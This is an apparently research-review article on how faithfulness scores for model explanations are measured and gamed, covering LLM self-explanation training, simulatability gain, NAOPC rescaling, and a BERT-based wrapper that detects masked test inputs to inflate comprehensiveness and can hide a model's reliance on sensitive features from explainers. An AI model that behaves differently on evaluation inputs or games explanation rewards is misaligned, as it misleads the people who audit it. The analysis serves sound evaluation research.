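The comprehensiveness of a single word is the fall in the probability of the model's answer when that word is redacted. The word with the largest fall became the target explanation. For "I hate waking up early", the three targets would be "hate", "I [REDACTED] waking up early" and "I love waking up early". Tulu-2 itself supplied the replacement word. A word could be chosen even if redacting it did not change the answer. On Sentiment140, redacting the chosen word changed the answer for 34.2 per cent of texts with the smaller model and 30.4 per cent with the larger one.

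Each training run used about 50,000 of these explanations for one task and one style, mixed with 10,000 of Tulu-2's original training examples to stop the model from forgetting other skills. The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed the test before and after training.

| Style | Model | Sentiment140 | SNLI | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 7B | 12.0 → 30.0 | 19.9 → 45.7 | 24.8 → 19.9 |
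| Attribution | 13B | 14.0 → 25.5 | 17.7 → 29.9 | 18.5 → 28.1 |
| Redaction | 7B | 10.2 → 27.1 | 24.4 → 35.5 | 23.7 → 32.3 |
| Redaction | 13B | 11.0 → 20.4 | 31.7 → 30.6 | 14.9 → 26.5 |
| Counterfactual | 7B | 17.3 → 24.1 | 7.6 → 17.0 | 8.7 → 24.9 |
| Counterfactual | 13B | 30.3 → 59.5 | 24.3 → 19.2 | 4.9 → 41.7 |

Scores rose after training in 15 of the 18 cases, but only the attribution scores cover nearly the same texts before and after. Doi and colleagues excluded explanations that broke the format rules, and before this training the models often broke them in the other two explanation styles. On Sentiment140, for example, the smaller model's redaction score was computed from 886 of 5,000 texts before training and 4,706 after.

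Attribution training raised the smaller model's score on Sentiment140 from 21.6 to 45.1 per cent and the larger one's from 23.4 to 43.5 per cent when the models could name as many words as they liked. The gains held when Doi and colleagues compared only explanations with the same number of words. Attribution training also generalized best. Training the larger model on tweets raised its attribution score by 7.2 points on SNLI and 4.4 points on AGNews, whereas the other two styles transferred poorly to new tasks.

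Doi and colleagues also report gains between styles, but they measured some of these on very few texts. After attribution training on AGNews, only one of the larger model's redactions met the format rules.

### Better words or less stable answers?

The Sentiment140 results are the best evidence that the models learned to name better words. With two labels, the word that lowers the predicted label's probability most should change the answer if any single word can. The untrained 7B model's 34.2 per cent is therefore roughly the highest score that any choice of one word could have achieved on that model. The words it originally named scored 12.4 per cent on the same texts. After training, its attribution score on new texts was 30.0 per cent, which is below that maximum, so a better choice of words could explain the whole gain. If the maximum stayed the same, the model now names a word that changes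 the answer in almost nine out of ten texts that have one, up from about a third.

However, the ceiling may have moved, because training changed the answers. After attribution training, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 73.7 to 80.4 per cent on Sentiment140, but fell from 76.0 to 68.5 per cent on SNLI and from 75.0 to 53.2 per cent on AGNews. Doi and colleagues say that accuracy did not change significantly, which is hard to accept given the 22-point loss on AGNews.

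Training unrelated to explanations can also change the score. As a baseline, Doi and colleagues trained the models on the correct labels alone. Accuracy on AGNews rose to about 90 per cent, while the attribution score fell by about half, from 24.8 to 12.7 per cent for the smaller model and from 18.5 to 9.9 per cent for the larger. The models may have started naming words that influenced their answers less, or, as better classifiers, they may have kept their answers more often when one word was removed from a headline.

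The generalization results don't rule out brittleness either, because a model whose answers changed more easily would also score higher with several words, on unfamiliar tasks and in other styles. The words that the trained 13B model named most often in explanations that passed the test look sensible, such as "not", "hate" and "love" for tweets and "Iraq" and "Google" for headlines. But Doi and colleagues give no list for the untrained model to compare them with.

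Another problem is that the attribution prompt asks for a word without which "the sentiment cannot be determined", yet the model must then label the redacted tweet "Positive" or "Negative". If the model rightly finds the remaining text uninformative, it has to guess, and the explanation passes only if the guess differs from the first answer. The placeholder itself may also affect the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests are poorly suited to self-explanations, partly because language models can react to changes as slight as spacing, capitalization and punctuation.

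Doi and colleagues report no scores for redacting random words, the single-word version of the random-order control. Swapping the explanations would test for fragility even more directly. Redacting the trained model's chosen words in texts given to the untrained model would show whether the choice of words had improved, because the model's behaviour would stay fixed. Each of their evaluations took under two minutes on one graphics processor, so both checks would have taken little computing time.

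Another way to keep a model's behaviour fixed is to train a separate copy to explain it. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions, then trained an explainer to predict whether removing the hint would change the original model's answer, and what the new answer would be. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B got both parts right for 83.4 per cent of questions about the original Qwen3-8B, compared with 8.9 per cent without training. A trained Llama model of similar size reached 58.1 per cent. The original model never changed, so the gain can't come from it becoming more brittle. The drawback is that the copy explains the original model's answers rather than its own.

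### Rewarding explanations that mention an influence

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) insert text into the input instead of removing it. They add either a random word or a biasing remark, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Let $\mathcal{I}$ be 1 if the insertion changes the model's answer and 0 otherwise, and let $\mathcal{M}$ be 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 otherwise. An explanation earns a reward of 1 if $\mathcal{I} = \mathcal{M}$ and 0 if not. During reinforcement learning, the model writes 16 explanations for each prompt, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely.

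The metric, Phi-CCT, is the correlation between $\mathcal{I}$ and $\mathcal{M}$ over a whole dataset. A model that changes its answer more often does not score higher unless its mentions of the insertions track those changes. Cheah and colleagues also balanced the data so that half the insertions changed the untrained model's answer, so a model does not score well by never mentioning the insertions or by always mentioning them. The table shows Phi-CCT before and after training, first on new questions from the two training datasets and then on two other datasets.

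| Insertion | Model | Training datasets | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Llama3.1-8B | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Random word | Qwen3-8B | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Biasing remark | Llama3.1-8B | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Biasing remark | Qwen3-8B | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

The gains on familiar datasets are large, but only those from training on biasing remarks carried over well to other datasets. Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was weak. In the paper's text, Llama scores 0.178 when trained on random words and tested on biasing remarks, but in the results table that score is 0.057, and 0.178 is the score for the reverse.

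Mentioning an inserted word is also only weak evidence that an explanation is honest. One question asks what Remy, who is in a hurry to give directions, will want to do next. Inserting "tutorially" into the second option made Llama switch to the first, which is about making sure the directions are accurate. The trained model's explanation says that Remy would give directions without worrying whether they were accurate or "organized in a tutorially fashion". This contradicts the chosen answer and doesn't say that the word had any effect, but the explanation earned the full reward because it mentions the word.

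Cheah and colleagues checked for some forms of gaming. Explanations became shorter after training, but they did not copy more of the prompt. The study did not control for changes in the model's behaviour. The influence labels came from the original model, so the model could not earn reward during training by changing its answers, but its answers could still drift as its parameters changed. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure this drift or any change in task performance. It is also unclear whose answers they used for the final scores. According to the paper's section on training, they used the trained model's answers, but according to its limitations section, they used the original model's. If they used the original model's, a high score would show that the explanations describe the original model, which may behave differently from the trained one.

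### Predicting answers to altered inputs

Another approach asks whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, give a second language model, the predictor, a question and the first model's answer. The predictor must guess how the first model will answer a slightly different question, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. If its accuracy is $a_{no}$ without the explanation and $a_{exp}$ with it, the normalized simulatability gain, or NSG, is:

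$$\text{NSG} = \frac{a_{exp} - a_{no}}{1 - a_{no}}$$

An NSG of 1 means the explanation allowed perfect prediction, 0 means it did not help, and a negative value means it made predictions worse. In most of the seven datasets, the questions describe a person, such as a patient who may have heart disease. Each altered question is another real record that differs in at most two features, so the model never receives the strange inputs that masking produces.

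Across 18 models, NSG ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. To test how much the score depends on a model's knowledge of itself, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanations with ones from other models that had given the same answer. The substitutes scored between 28.0 and 33.2 per cent, 1.7 to 4.3 points below the models' own explanations. Around nine tenths of the score therefore came from information that another model could supply. That information may still be accurate, but a high NSG is weak evidence that a model has reported on its own workings.

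NSG can also rise because the model's behaviour changes to match its explanations. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) delete the parts of the prompt that the explanation does not credit and ask the question again. This raised NSG from −0.08 to 0.21 on questions where a user's hint had changed Qwen3.5-9B's answer. The change may well be welcome, since an unacknowledged hint no longer sways the answer, but NSG rises because the model gives new answers, not because it explains the old ones better.

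Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model when its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, lets a predictor guess its answer to an altered question. As a control, they also track a predictor given only the original answer. If that predictor improves too, the model's answers have become easier to guess without the reasoning. With altered questions written by a language model, the reasoning became more helpful on two of four datasets, where its advantage over the answer alone grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0. On the other two, prediction accuracy rose because the answers had become more predictable. They also mixed the model's own answers to altered questions into the training data to keep its behaviour stable.

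### How inconsistency limits the score

A model that answers the same question differently on different attempts is hard to predict, even when its explanation is good. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, use this to separate two causes of a lower NSG. They trained three models to reason in fewer words, which makes them cheaper to run, and tested whether the shorter reasoning was still a good guide to the models' answers. NSG fell significantly in 11 of 15 combinations of model and training setting.

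For example, a method called GLP rewards a response for being shorter than the model's other responses to the same problem. It shortened the reasoning of Qwen3-4B by 75 per cent and lowered its NSG from 32.7 to 23.0 per cent. The analysis begins with the model before this training:

1. Predictors guessed 66.6 per cent of its answers without the reasoning and 77.5 per cent with it, which gives the NSG of 32.7 per cent.
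2. Lewis-Lim and colleagues sampled ten answers to each altered question and noted the most common one.
3. They scored an imaginary "oracle" predictor that always guesses the most common answer. Its accuracy, worked back from the published bound, was 88.0 per cent. The other 12 per cent of answers departed from the model's usual choice, and no explanation could have revealed which ones would.
4. Putting the oracle's accuracy into the NSG formula gives (88.0 − 66.6) / (100 − 66.6), or 64 per cent. This is the upper bound on the model's NSG.

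Even the untrained models' explanations scored only 29.8 to 38.4 per cent, about half of the upper bounds of 64.0 to 73.0 per cent.

GLP lowered the bound for Qwen3-4B from 64.0 to 49.2 per cent. To divide up the fall from 32.7 to 23.0 per cent, Lewis-Lim and colleagues assume that equally informative reasoning would still achieve the same fraction of the bound, 32.7 / 64.0, or 0.51. That fraction of the new bound is 25.1 per cent, so they attribute the fall from 32.7 to 25.1 to inconsistency and the remaining fall to 23.0 to less informative reasoning. By their calculation, inconsistency explains 80 per cent of the loss.

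The table compares this with other results. L1 is a method that states a target length in the prompt, which is 512 tokens for "low" and 3,000 for "high". Consistency is the share of the ten sampled answers that match the most common one.

| Model | Training | Consistency (%) | NSG (%) | Upper bound (%) | Loss due to inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 89.1 | 32.7 | 64.0 | |
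| Qwen3-4B | GLP | 84.9 | 23.0 | 49.2 | 80% |
| Qwen3-4B | L1, low | 88.0 | 24.6 | 60.5 | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 90.9 | 29.8 | 66.4 | |
| Qwen3-8B | GLP | 90.9 | 33.1 | 67.5 | No loss |
| Qwen3-8B | L1, high | 87.8 | 25.3 | 59.1 | 72% |

Inconsistency explained more than half the loss in eight of the 11 cases. The low L1 target for Qwen3-4B is an exception. NSG fell by about as much as with GLP, but the answers stayed nearly as consistent, so the reasoning had become a worse guide to them. Across all 15 settings, changes in NSG correlated much more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in reasoning length (0.46).

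The percentages depend on the assumption about fractions, and counting the predictors' mistakes instead gives a somewhat different split. For Qwen3-4B with GLP, mistakes that even the oracle would make rose from 12.0 to 18.2 per cent of answers, while avoidable mistakes fell from 10.5 to 9.4 per cent, so inconsistency would explain the entire increase. With the low L1 target, it would explain a little under half. Under both methods, inconsistency explains more of the increase with GLP than with the low L1 target.

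When a model becomes inconsistent, its explanation may also be partly at fault. On a dataset about diabetes, the third model, Olmo3-7B, originally answered yes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no for 99 per cent of the rest. Its reasoning correctly named glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, its reasoning still named glucose as the main risk factor, but the model answered yes in about half of its samples for prediabetic patients and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its NSG on this dataset fell from 76.7 to 11.8 per cent. The bound attributes much of that loss to the model, but reasoning that presents a nearly random answer as a decision based on glucose is also misleading. If predictors gave probabilities instead of single answers, an explanation that admitted the uncertainty would get credit for it.

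NSG also averages over altered questions that change the model's answer and those that don't. When the answer changed, the untrained models' reasoning lowered predictors' accuracy by 2 to 3 points, and efficiency training lowered it by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings. In one pair of patients who differed only in genetic risk, Olmo3-7B answered no for low risk and yes for medium risk. Its reasoning for the low-risk patient dismissed genetic risk and relied on glucose. All three predictors given this reasoning wrongly predicted no for the medium-risk patient, while all three without it correctly predicted yes. The overall NSG is positive because the reasoning helps predictors recognise when the answer will stay the same.

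An unstable model therefore tends to score lower on NSG, the opposite of what happens with a deletion score. A changed answer raises NSG only if the explanation helped someone predict it. However, the consistency bound detects only some kinds of instability. Classifiers A and B, the linear models with the same weights and different thresholds, each always give the same answer when shown the same review, so an oracle would predict both perfectly. The bound would be 100 per cent for each, even though removing one word changes B's answer.

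## A wrapper that raises scores without changing predictions

Training that raises a deletion score usually changes the model's predictions too, which makes the higher score hard to interpret. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the classifier and its explanations as they were. They added a wrapper, a second program that changed the classifier's output only for texts with words missing. In one case this raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89.

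### How the wrapper works

A deletion test runs a classifier on the whole text, on the explanation alone, and on the text with the explanation removed. The incomplete versions rarely look like normal writing. In one example, removing the explanation "like acting is great" from the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." leaves "I this movie. The". Another classifier can learn to tell such fragments from real reviews.

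Hsia and colleagues trained a BERT model, the detector, to do this. They trained it on each training text in full, on the explanation alone (the 10 per cent of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest), and on the remainder. The detector must also identify the label that the classifier gave to the whole text, because that label determines which probability the wrapper changes. On a task with two labels, it therefore sorts inputs into five categories: whole texts, explanations for each label, and remainders for each label. Each combination of classifier and attribution method needs its own detector.

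The wrapper's output depends on the category:

- For a whole text, it returns the classifier's own probabilities.
- For an explanation alone, it returns a probability of 1 for the label that the detector identified.
- For a text without its explanation, it returns 0 for that label and 1 for another.

In the example, the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 for the whole review and 0.4 without the explanation, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. The wrapper replaces the 0.4 with 0, which raises the score to 0.7.

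### The limits on the two scores

No wrapper could do better than this. Let $c$ be the classifier's confidence in its predicted label on the whole text, $m(r)$ its confidence on the explanation alone, and $m(x \setminus r)$ its confidence on the remainder. Hsia and colleagues reverse the original sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both scores. Since no probability can be below 0 or above 1:

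$$\text{comprehensiveness} = c - m(x \setminus r) \le c$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(r) - c \le 1 - c$$

When the scores are added, $c$ cancels out:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} + \text{sufficiency} = m(r) - m(x \setminus r) \le 1$$

A wrapper with a perfect detector reaches all three limits. Raising either score further requires changing $c$, which lowers the limit on the other.

The limits also affect comparisons between ordinary models. A classifier with 0.99 confidence can score up to 0.99 on comprehensiveness but only 0.01 on sufficiency, while one with 0.6 confidence can score up to 0.6 on comprehensiveness and 0.4 on sufficiency.

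### Results on film reviews and yes-or-no questions

Hsia and colleagues tested the wrapper on five datasets from the ERASER benchmark. The table shows scores without and with the wrapper on Movies (film reviews) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). The classifier's F1 score stayed at 92.4 on Movies and 58.4 on BoolQ.

| Explanation | Movies, comprehensiveness | Movies, sufficiency | BoolQ, comprehensiveness | BoolQ, sufficiency |
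|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | −0.11 → −0.09 | 0.05 → 0.59 | −0.01 → 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | −0.08 → −0.09 | 0.03 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.25 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | −0.01 → 0.00 | 0.09 → 0.73 | 0.08 → 0.26 |
| Random words | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.06 → 0.12 | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.06 → 0.12 |

On BoolQ, the wrapper raised comprehensiveness by 0.63 on average and sufficiency by 0.20. With LIME, the sum of the two scores reached the maximum of 1.00, although the classifier was poor at the task. On Movies, the wrapper raised comprehensiveness by 0.59 on average. Random words scored 0.65 with the wrapper, while LIME, the best of the real methods, scored 0.38 without it.

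The Movies scores for random words are probably a copying error, because all four are identical to those for BoolQ. The classifier's confidence on Movies averaged about 0.99, so sufficiency could not have exceeded about 0.01, yet the printed score is 0.12. The conclusion still holds, because the detector for random words on Movies classified 85.0 per cent of its inputs correctly. If a third of those inputs were texts without their explanations, it misclassified at most 45 per cent of them, which leaves a comprehensiveness of at least 0.54. On MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the wrapper raised the score for random words from 0.10 to 0.75, while the best score without the wrapper was 0.31.

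Sufficiency hardly changed on Movies because the classifier was already very confident. The reported average gain of 0.05 comes almost entirely from the doubtful scores for random words.

The detector's mistakes explain why most sums fall short of 1. Its accuracy ranged from 85.0 to 93.7 per cent on Movies and from 91.8 to 99.8 per cent on BoolQ, and fell as low as 77.5 per cent on another dataset. With attention explanations on Movies, accuracy was 93.3 per cent, or about 20 mistakes for every 100 reviews, since each review supplies three inputs. Nearly all of these mistakes must have been on incomplete texts, because the detectors correctly identified 99 per cent of whole texts on average. If each mistake lowers a review's sum by 1, the average sum should be about 0.80, which is the figure Hsia and colleagues report.

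The wrapper can change predictions when it makes mistakes on whole texts. F1 fell by up to 1.5 points on MultiRC and the fact-checking dataset FEVER.

### Scores that depend on incomplete texts

The experiment shows that changing only how a model behaves on incomplete texts can greatly raise its comprehensiveness score. Classifier B, the linear model with the higher threshold, was less confident than classifier A on the whole review, and that difference was a clue. A perfect wrapper leaves no such clue, because it doesn't change confidence or accuracy on real reviews.

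The wrapped classifier is arguably a new model, and its output does depend on the highlighted words in the narrow sense that removing them changes the answer. But removing words picked at random also changes the answer, and someone who reads an explanation usually wants to know why the model gave that label to the whole text.

The explanations might also change if an evaluator applied LIME or integrated gradients to the whole wrapped model. Both methods run the model on altered inputs, which the detector might misclassify as test fragments. Hsia and colleagues note that earlier researchers used a similar wrapper to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature from LIME and SHAP.

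A random-order control would catch a wrapper whose detector also reacts to random deletions, because the random-order score would rise along with the important-first score. A wrapper whose detector reacts only when the highlighted words are missing would pass the control. Hsia and colleagues did not report how a detector trained on one attribution method responds to other deletions.

### Goodhart's law

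Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. Hsia and colleagues argue that this applies to these scores and disqualifies them as benchmarks, since benchmarks exist to make people compete for higher scores. Lowering the error rate on ImageNet, a benchmark for image classification, required real advances in computer vision, whereas raising comprehensiveness requires only a detector. Hsia and colleagues do not rule out better measures, and note that privacy researchers went through several formal definitions before settling on differential privacy.

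Benchmark organisers could forbid special treatment of masked inputs. The rule would be easy to enforce against a separate wrapper, but much harder to enforce against a single network that had learned the same behaviour, because the network would have no separate part that detects masking.

Other faithfulness scores have similar weaknesses. One test of self-explanations inserts words into a prompt and counts how often the explanation mentions the ones that changed the answer. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) shows that a model can get a perfect score by repeating its whole input as the explanation. The correlation that Cheah and colleagues use prevents this. Evaluators can also influence results without changing the model. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) points out that faithfulness metrics have at least three settings to choose, which leaves room for manipulation.

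### Training that could produce the same behaviour

Hsia and colleagues built the wrapper deliberately, so their experiment does not show that ordinary training produces the same behavior. Ordinary classifiers train only on whole texts, and nothing in that training directly rewards low confidence on fragments.

A training loss that includes masked texts can reward the wrapper's behaviour. In *UNIREX*, Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers with a comprehensiveness penalty much like IvRA's, which shrinks as the model's error grows on texts without their explanations. A second penalty grows with the model's error on the explanation alone. Together, the penalties favour the outputs that the wrapper is hand-coded to produce. In most versions of UNIREX, they adjust only the classifier, fitting it to the explanation, because gradients cannot pass through the step that selects the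 top-ranked words.

The model can do this by relying more on the highlighted words when it processes a whole text. It can also learn to detect when those words are missing and lower its confidence only then, as the wrapper does. This second solution is more likely if deletions leave obvious traces and the loss doesn't penalise the model for losing confidence when unimportant words are missing. The sufficiency penalty gives some protection, because a model that loses confidence on every fragment will do badly when it is given only the explanation.

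Chan and colleagues trained versions of the classifier on SST with different kinds of explanation. The table gives sufficiency with its original sign, so lower is better.

| Training | Explanation used in the test | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Integrated gradients | 0.119 | 0.258 | 93.8 |
| UNIREX | Random words | 0.171 | 0.327 | 94.1 |
| UNIREX | Words that people marked as evidence | 0.232 | 0.249 | 93.8 |
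| UNIREX | Words that people did not mark | 0.242 | 0.357 | 93.5 |
| UNIREX | Integrated gradients | 0.292 | 0.171 | 93.0 |

After training, random words scored higher on comprehensiveness than integrated gradients did on the ordinary classifier. Words that people had not marked as evidence scored about as well as words that they had. This suggests that the penalty can teach a model to react to the loss of almost any words, but Chan and colleagues do not report how random or unmarked words scored on the ordinary classifier. They also computed integrated gradients in only three steps to save time. With 1,000 steps, integrated gradients scored 0.278 on the ordinary classifier, nearly as high as after UNIREX training.

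The model trained with random words does not behave like the wrapper, because its sufficiency is worse than the ordinary classifier's. It may have become less confident on fragments in general. With integrated gradients, both scores improved on SST and Movies. On Movies, comprehensiveness rose from 0.134 to 0.505, while F1 fell from 95.3 to 93.3. Those gains could come from relying more on the highlighted words, from detecting when they are missing, or from both. Deleting random words from texts given to the trained models would have helped separate these explanations.

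### Whether rescaling would catch the wrapper

Edin and colleagues propose NAOPC, a normalized score that rescales AOPC between the lowest and highest values that any deletion order can reach on the same model and text. Hsia and colleagues did not test the wrapper against NAOPC, so the argument here rests on a toy example, not an experiment.

Classifier A gives the review "superb, funny, warm, clever" a 0.97 probability of being positive, and "superb" matters most. A bad explanation ranks the words in reverse, with "clever" first and "superb" last. Two wrappers could raise this explanation's score. A broad wrapper returns a probability of 0 for "positive" whenever any word is missing. A narrow wrapper returns 0 only for the four texts produced by deleting the words in that reversed order, and otherwise returns A's output.

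| | Classifier A | Broad wrapper | Narrow wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, correct order | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| AOPC, reversed order | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Lowest and highest AOPC for any order | 0.27 and 0.38 | 0.78 and 0.78 | 0.35 and 0.78 |
| Rescaled score, correct order | 1 | Undefined | 0.14 |
| Rescaled score, reversed order | 0 | Undefined | 1 |

Rescaling would expose the broad wrapper. Every order gets the same high score, so there is no range to rescale and no explanation has an advantage. Rescaling would fail badly against the narrow wrapper, because the reversed order is now the best possible order for the wrapped model. The bad explanation gets a perfect score, while the correct explanation of how A classifies the whole review gets only 0.14.

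A real detector would probably fall somewhere between the two. The detectors for random words classified about 85 to 92 per cent of inputs correctly on Movies and BoolQ, so a wrapper can react to many different deletions. But Hsia and colleagues trained their detectors on texts with 10 per cent of the tokens removed or kept, and NAOPC also uses many other percentages. An evaluator should therefore look at the lowest, highest and rescaled scores, because if even the worst deletion order makes confidence collapse at once, the model is reacting to deletion itself.

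### Encoding the label to defeat EVAL-X

Testing explanations on a separate model could also avoid the wrapper. EVAL-X, from *Have We Learned to Explain?* by Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, trains an evaluator model to predict the correct label from inputs in which each feature has a 50 per cent chance of being hidden. It then gives that model only the features in an explanation and measures how often the model predicts the correct label.

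Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X for systems in which one network selects features and another classifies the input from those features alone. When the two train together, the first can learn to encode the answer in its choice of features. One such system, L2X, selected a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and its classifier was right 96.0 per cent of the time because the pixel's position encoded the digit to predict. The EVAL-X evaluator had not learned this code and got only 11.4 per cent right, which is close to chance for ten digits. A model retrained on the selected pixels could have learned the code too, and its accuracy would then not have revealed the problem.

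Hsia and colleagues defeated EVAL-X by selecting words from which it could already predict the label. For each film review, they chose the words most typical of the original model's predicted label in the training data. The method uses nothing else about the model, so it cannot show why the model made its prediction. With 100 words, EVAL-X was right 92.4 per cent of the time, compared with 92.5 per cent for the original model. With ten words, its accuracy was 83.7 per cent, just inside the 10-point drop that Hsia and colleagues treat as the threshold for detection. With one word, it was only 61.5 per cent, so EVAL-X still detects this method when explanations are very short.

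Someone with access to the evaluator can do even better by searching each review for a single word that makes the evaluator predict the label they want. Someone without access can train similar evaluators on the same data and choose words by majority vote. In the experiment, this reached 91.0 per cent with 100 words.

With a separate evaluator, developers can't raise the score by changing how their own model handles fragments, but the score no longer depends on what that model relied on. If a classifier labelled a review "positive" because of its length, an explanation that highlighted "superb" would still score well.

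The selected words are evidence for the label, so it may seem reasonable for EVAL-X to reward them. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, offer a stricter test, under which an explanation is encoding if it has predictive power beyond the values of the features it shows. Hsia and colleagues' explanations would probably count as encoding, because the choice of which words to show also reveals the prediction.

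## Rescaling scores by each model's best and worst possible result

The same deletion score can be close to the best any explanation could achieve on one model and close to the worst on another. NAOPC corrects for this. A wrapper built to deceive could defeat it, but Edin and colleagues designed it for the more common problem of comparing ordinary models that respond differently to deletion.

### Four toy models with different limits

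Edin and colleagues explain the problem with small models that take four features, each either present (1) or absent (0). The first two are the linear models that spread and concentrate their weight:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$$

$$f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

A perfect explanation of $f_1$ ranks the features by their weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Deleting them one by one in that order lowers the output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, and the average of these falls is the explanation's comprehensiveness score, 0.75. For $f_2$ the falls are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, so a perfect explanation scores 0.90, which is higher only because $f_2$ relies on fewer features.

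Edin and colleagues compute sufficiency by deleting the least important features first, so a smaller average fall is better. Sufficiency is 0.50 for $f_1$ and 0.35 for $f_2$, which again favours $f_2$. With exact attributions, deleting the most important features first produces the largest possible average fall, and deleting the least important first produces the smallest. Scores for any explanation must therefore lie between 0.50 and 0.75 for $f_1$, and between 0.35 and 0.90 for $f_2$.

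The other two models combine their features in pairs:

$$f_3 = 0.7(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \lor x_4)$$

$$f_4 = 0.7(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \land x_4)$$

The symbol $\lor$ means "or", so a pair in $f_3$ counts if either feature is present. The symbol $\land$ means "and", so a pair in $f_4$ counts only if both are present.

The evidence in $f_3$ is redundant, so the first deletion never has any effect. The best order removes $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, with falls of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, an average of 0.60. The worst order removes one feature from each pair, then the other feature of the weaker pair, with falls of 0, 0, 0.3 and 1.0, an average of 0.325. In $f_4$, a single deletion breaks a pair. Removing $x_1$ and then $x_3$ gives falls of 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.925. The worst order, which removes the weaker pair first, still averages 0.65. The worst possible explanation of $f_4$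 therefore scores higher than the best possible explanation of $f_3$.

### The formula

NAOPC rescales the score between the two limits:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lower}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{upper}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lower}}}$$

The best deletion order gets 1 and the worst gets 0. (The paper's printed equation subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which would give values between −1 and 0, but its algorithm subtracts the lower limit, as here.) Sufficiency uses the same limits, but 0 is the best result because the deletions run in the opposite order.

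Perfect explanations of all four toy models now score 1. Rescaling also works for the fidelity scores of classifiers A and B, the linear models with the same weights but different thresholds. A's score of 0.25 is the top of its range (0 to 0.25), and B's score of 0.75 is the top of its range (0.50 to 0.75), so both become 1 and B no longer benefits from its higher threshold.

### Searching for the limits

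The exact version of NAOPC tries every deletion order. A text of $N$ words has $N!$ orders, or about 479 million for 12 words. The model's output depends only on which words are missing, so an evaluator who stored the results would need $2^N$ runs of the model, or 4,096 for 12 words. A 100-word review would still need $2^{100}$ runs, which is impossible.

The faster version uses beam search, which follows only the most promising orders. Edin and colleagues adapted it from Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*. To find the upper limit, the search proceeds as follows:

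1. Delete each word on its own and record how far the output falls.
2. Keep the $B$ words with the largest falls as the starts of $B$ possible orders. $B$ is called the beam size.
3. Extend each of these orders with every remaining word, add the new fall to its running total, and keep the $B$ highest totals.
4. Repeat until no words remain, then divide the highest total by $N$.

The lower limit comes from a second search that keeps the lowest totals. Finding the limits takes about $BN^2$ runs of the model. With a beam size of 5 on a high-end graphics processor, BERT took about one minute for a text of 100 tokens and about ten minutes for one of 512. An evaluator can reuse the limits for every attribution method tested on that model and text.

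Zhou and Shah had a different purpose. They reasoned that if a high deletion score makes an explanation good, one could search directly for the explanation with the highest score. They tried this with a RoBERTa classifier on SST sentences, which average 19 words, looking for the explanation with the largest difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
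|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.218 | 0.212 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| Beam search, $B$ = 100 | 0.740 | 0.020 |

The search beat every established method on both scores. Even with a beam size of 1, it reached a comprehensiveness of 0.717 in 0.38 seconds, compared with 4.75 seconds for LIME.

A beam search with a narrow beam can miss the best deletion order when words matter only in combination. For example, a model might compute $0.3x_1 + 0.7(x_2 \lor x_3)$. Deleting $x_1$ causes the largest immediate fall, so a search with a beam size of 1 deletes it first and gets an average fall of 0.53. The best order deletes $x_2$ first, which has no immediate effect, then $x_3$, and averages 0.57. The worst order averages 0.43. If an evaluator used 0.53 as the upper limit, an explanation that ranked the words in the best order would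 score 1.33 on a scale that should stop at 1.

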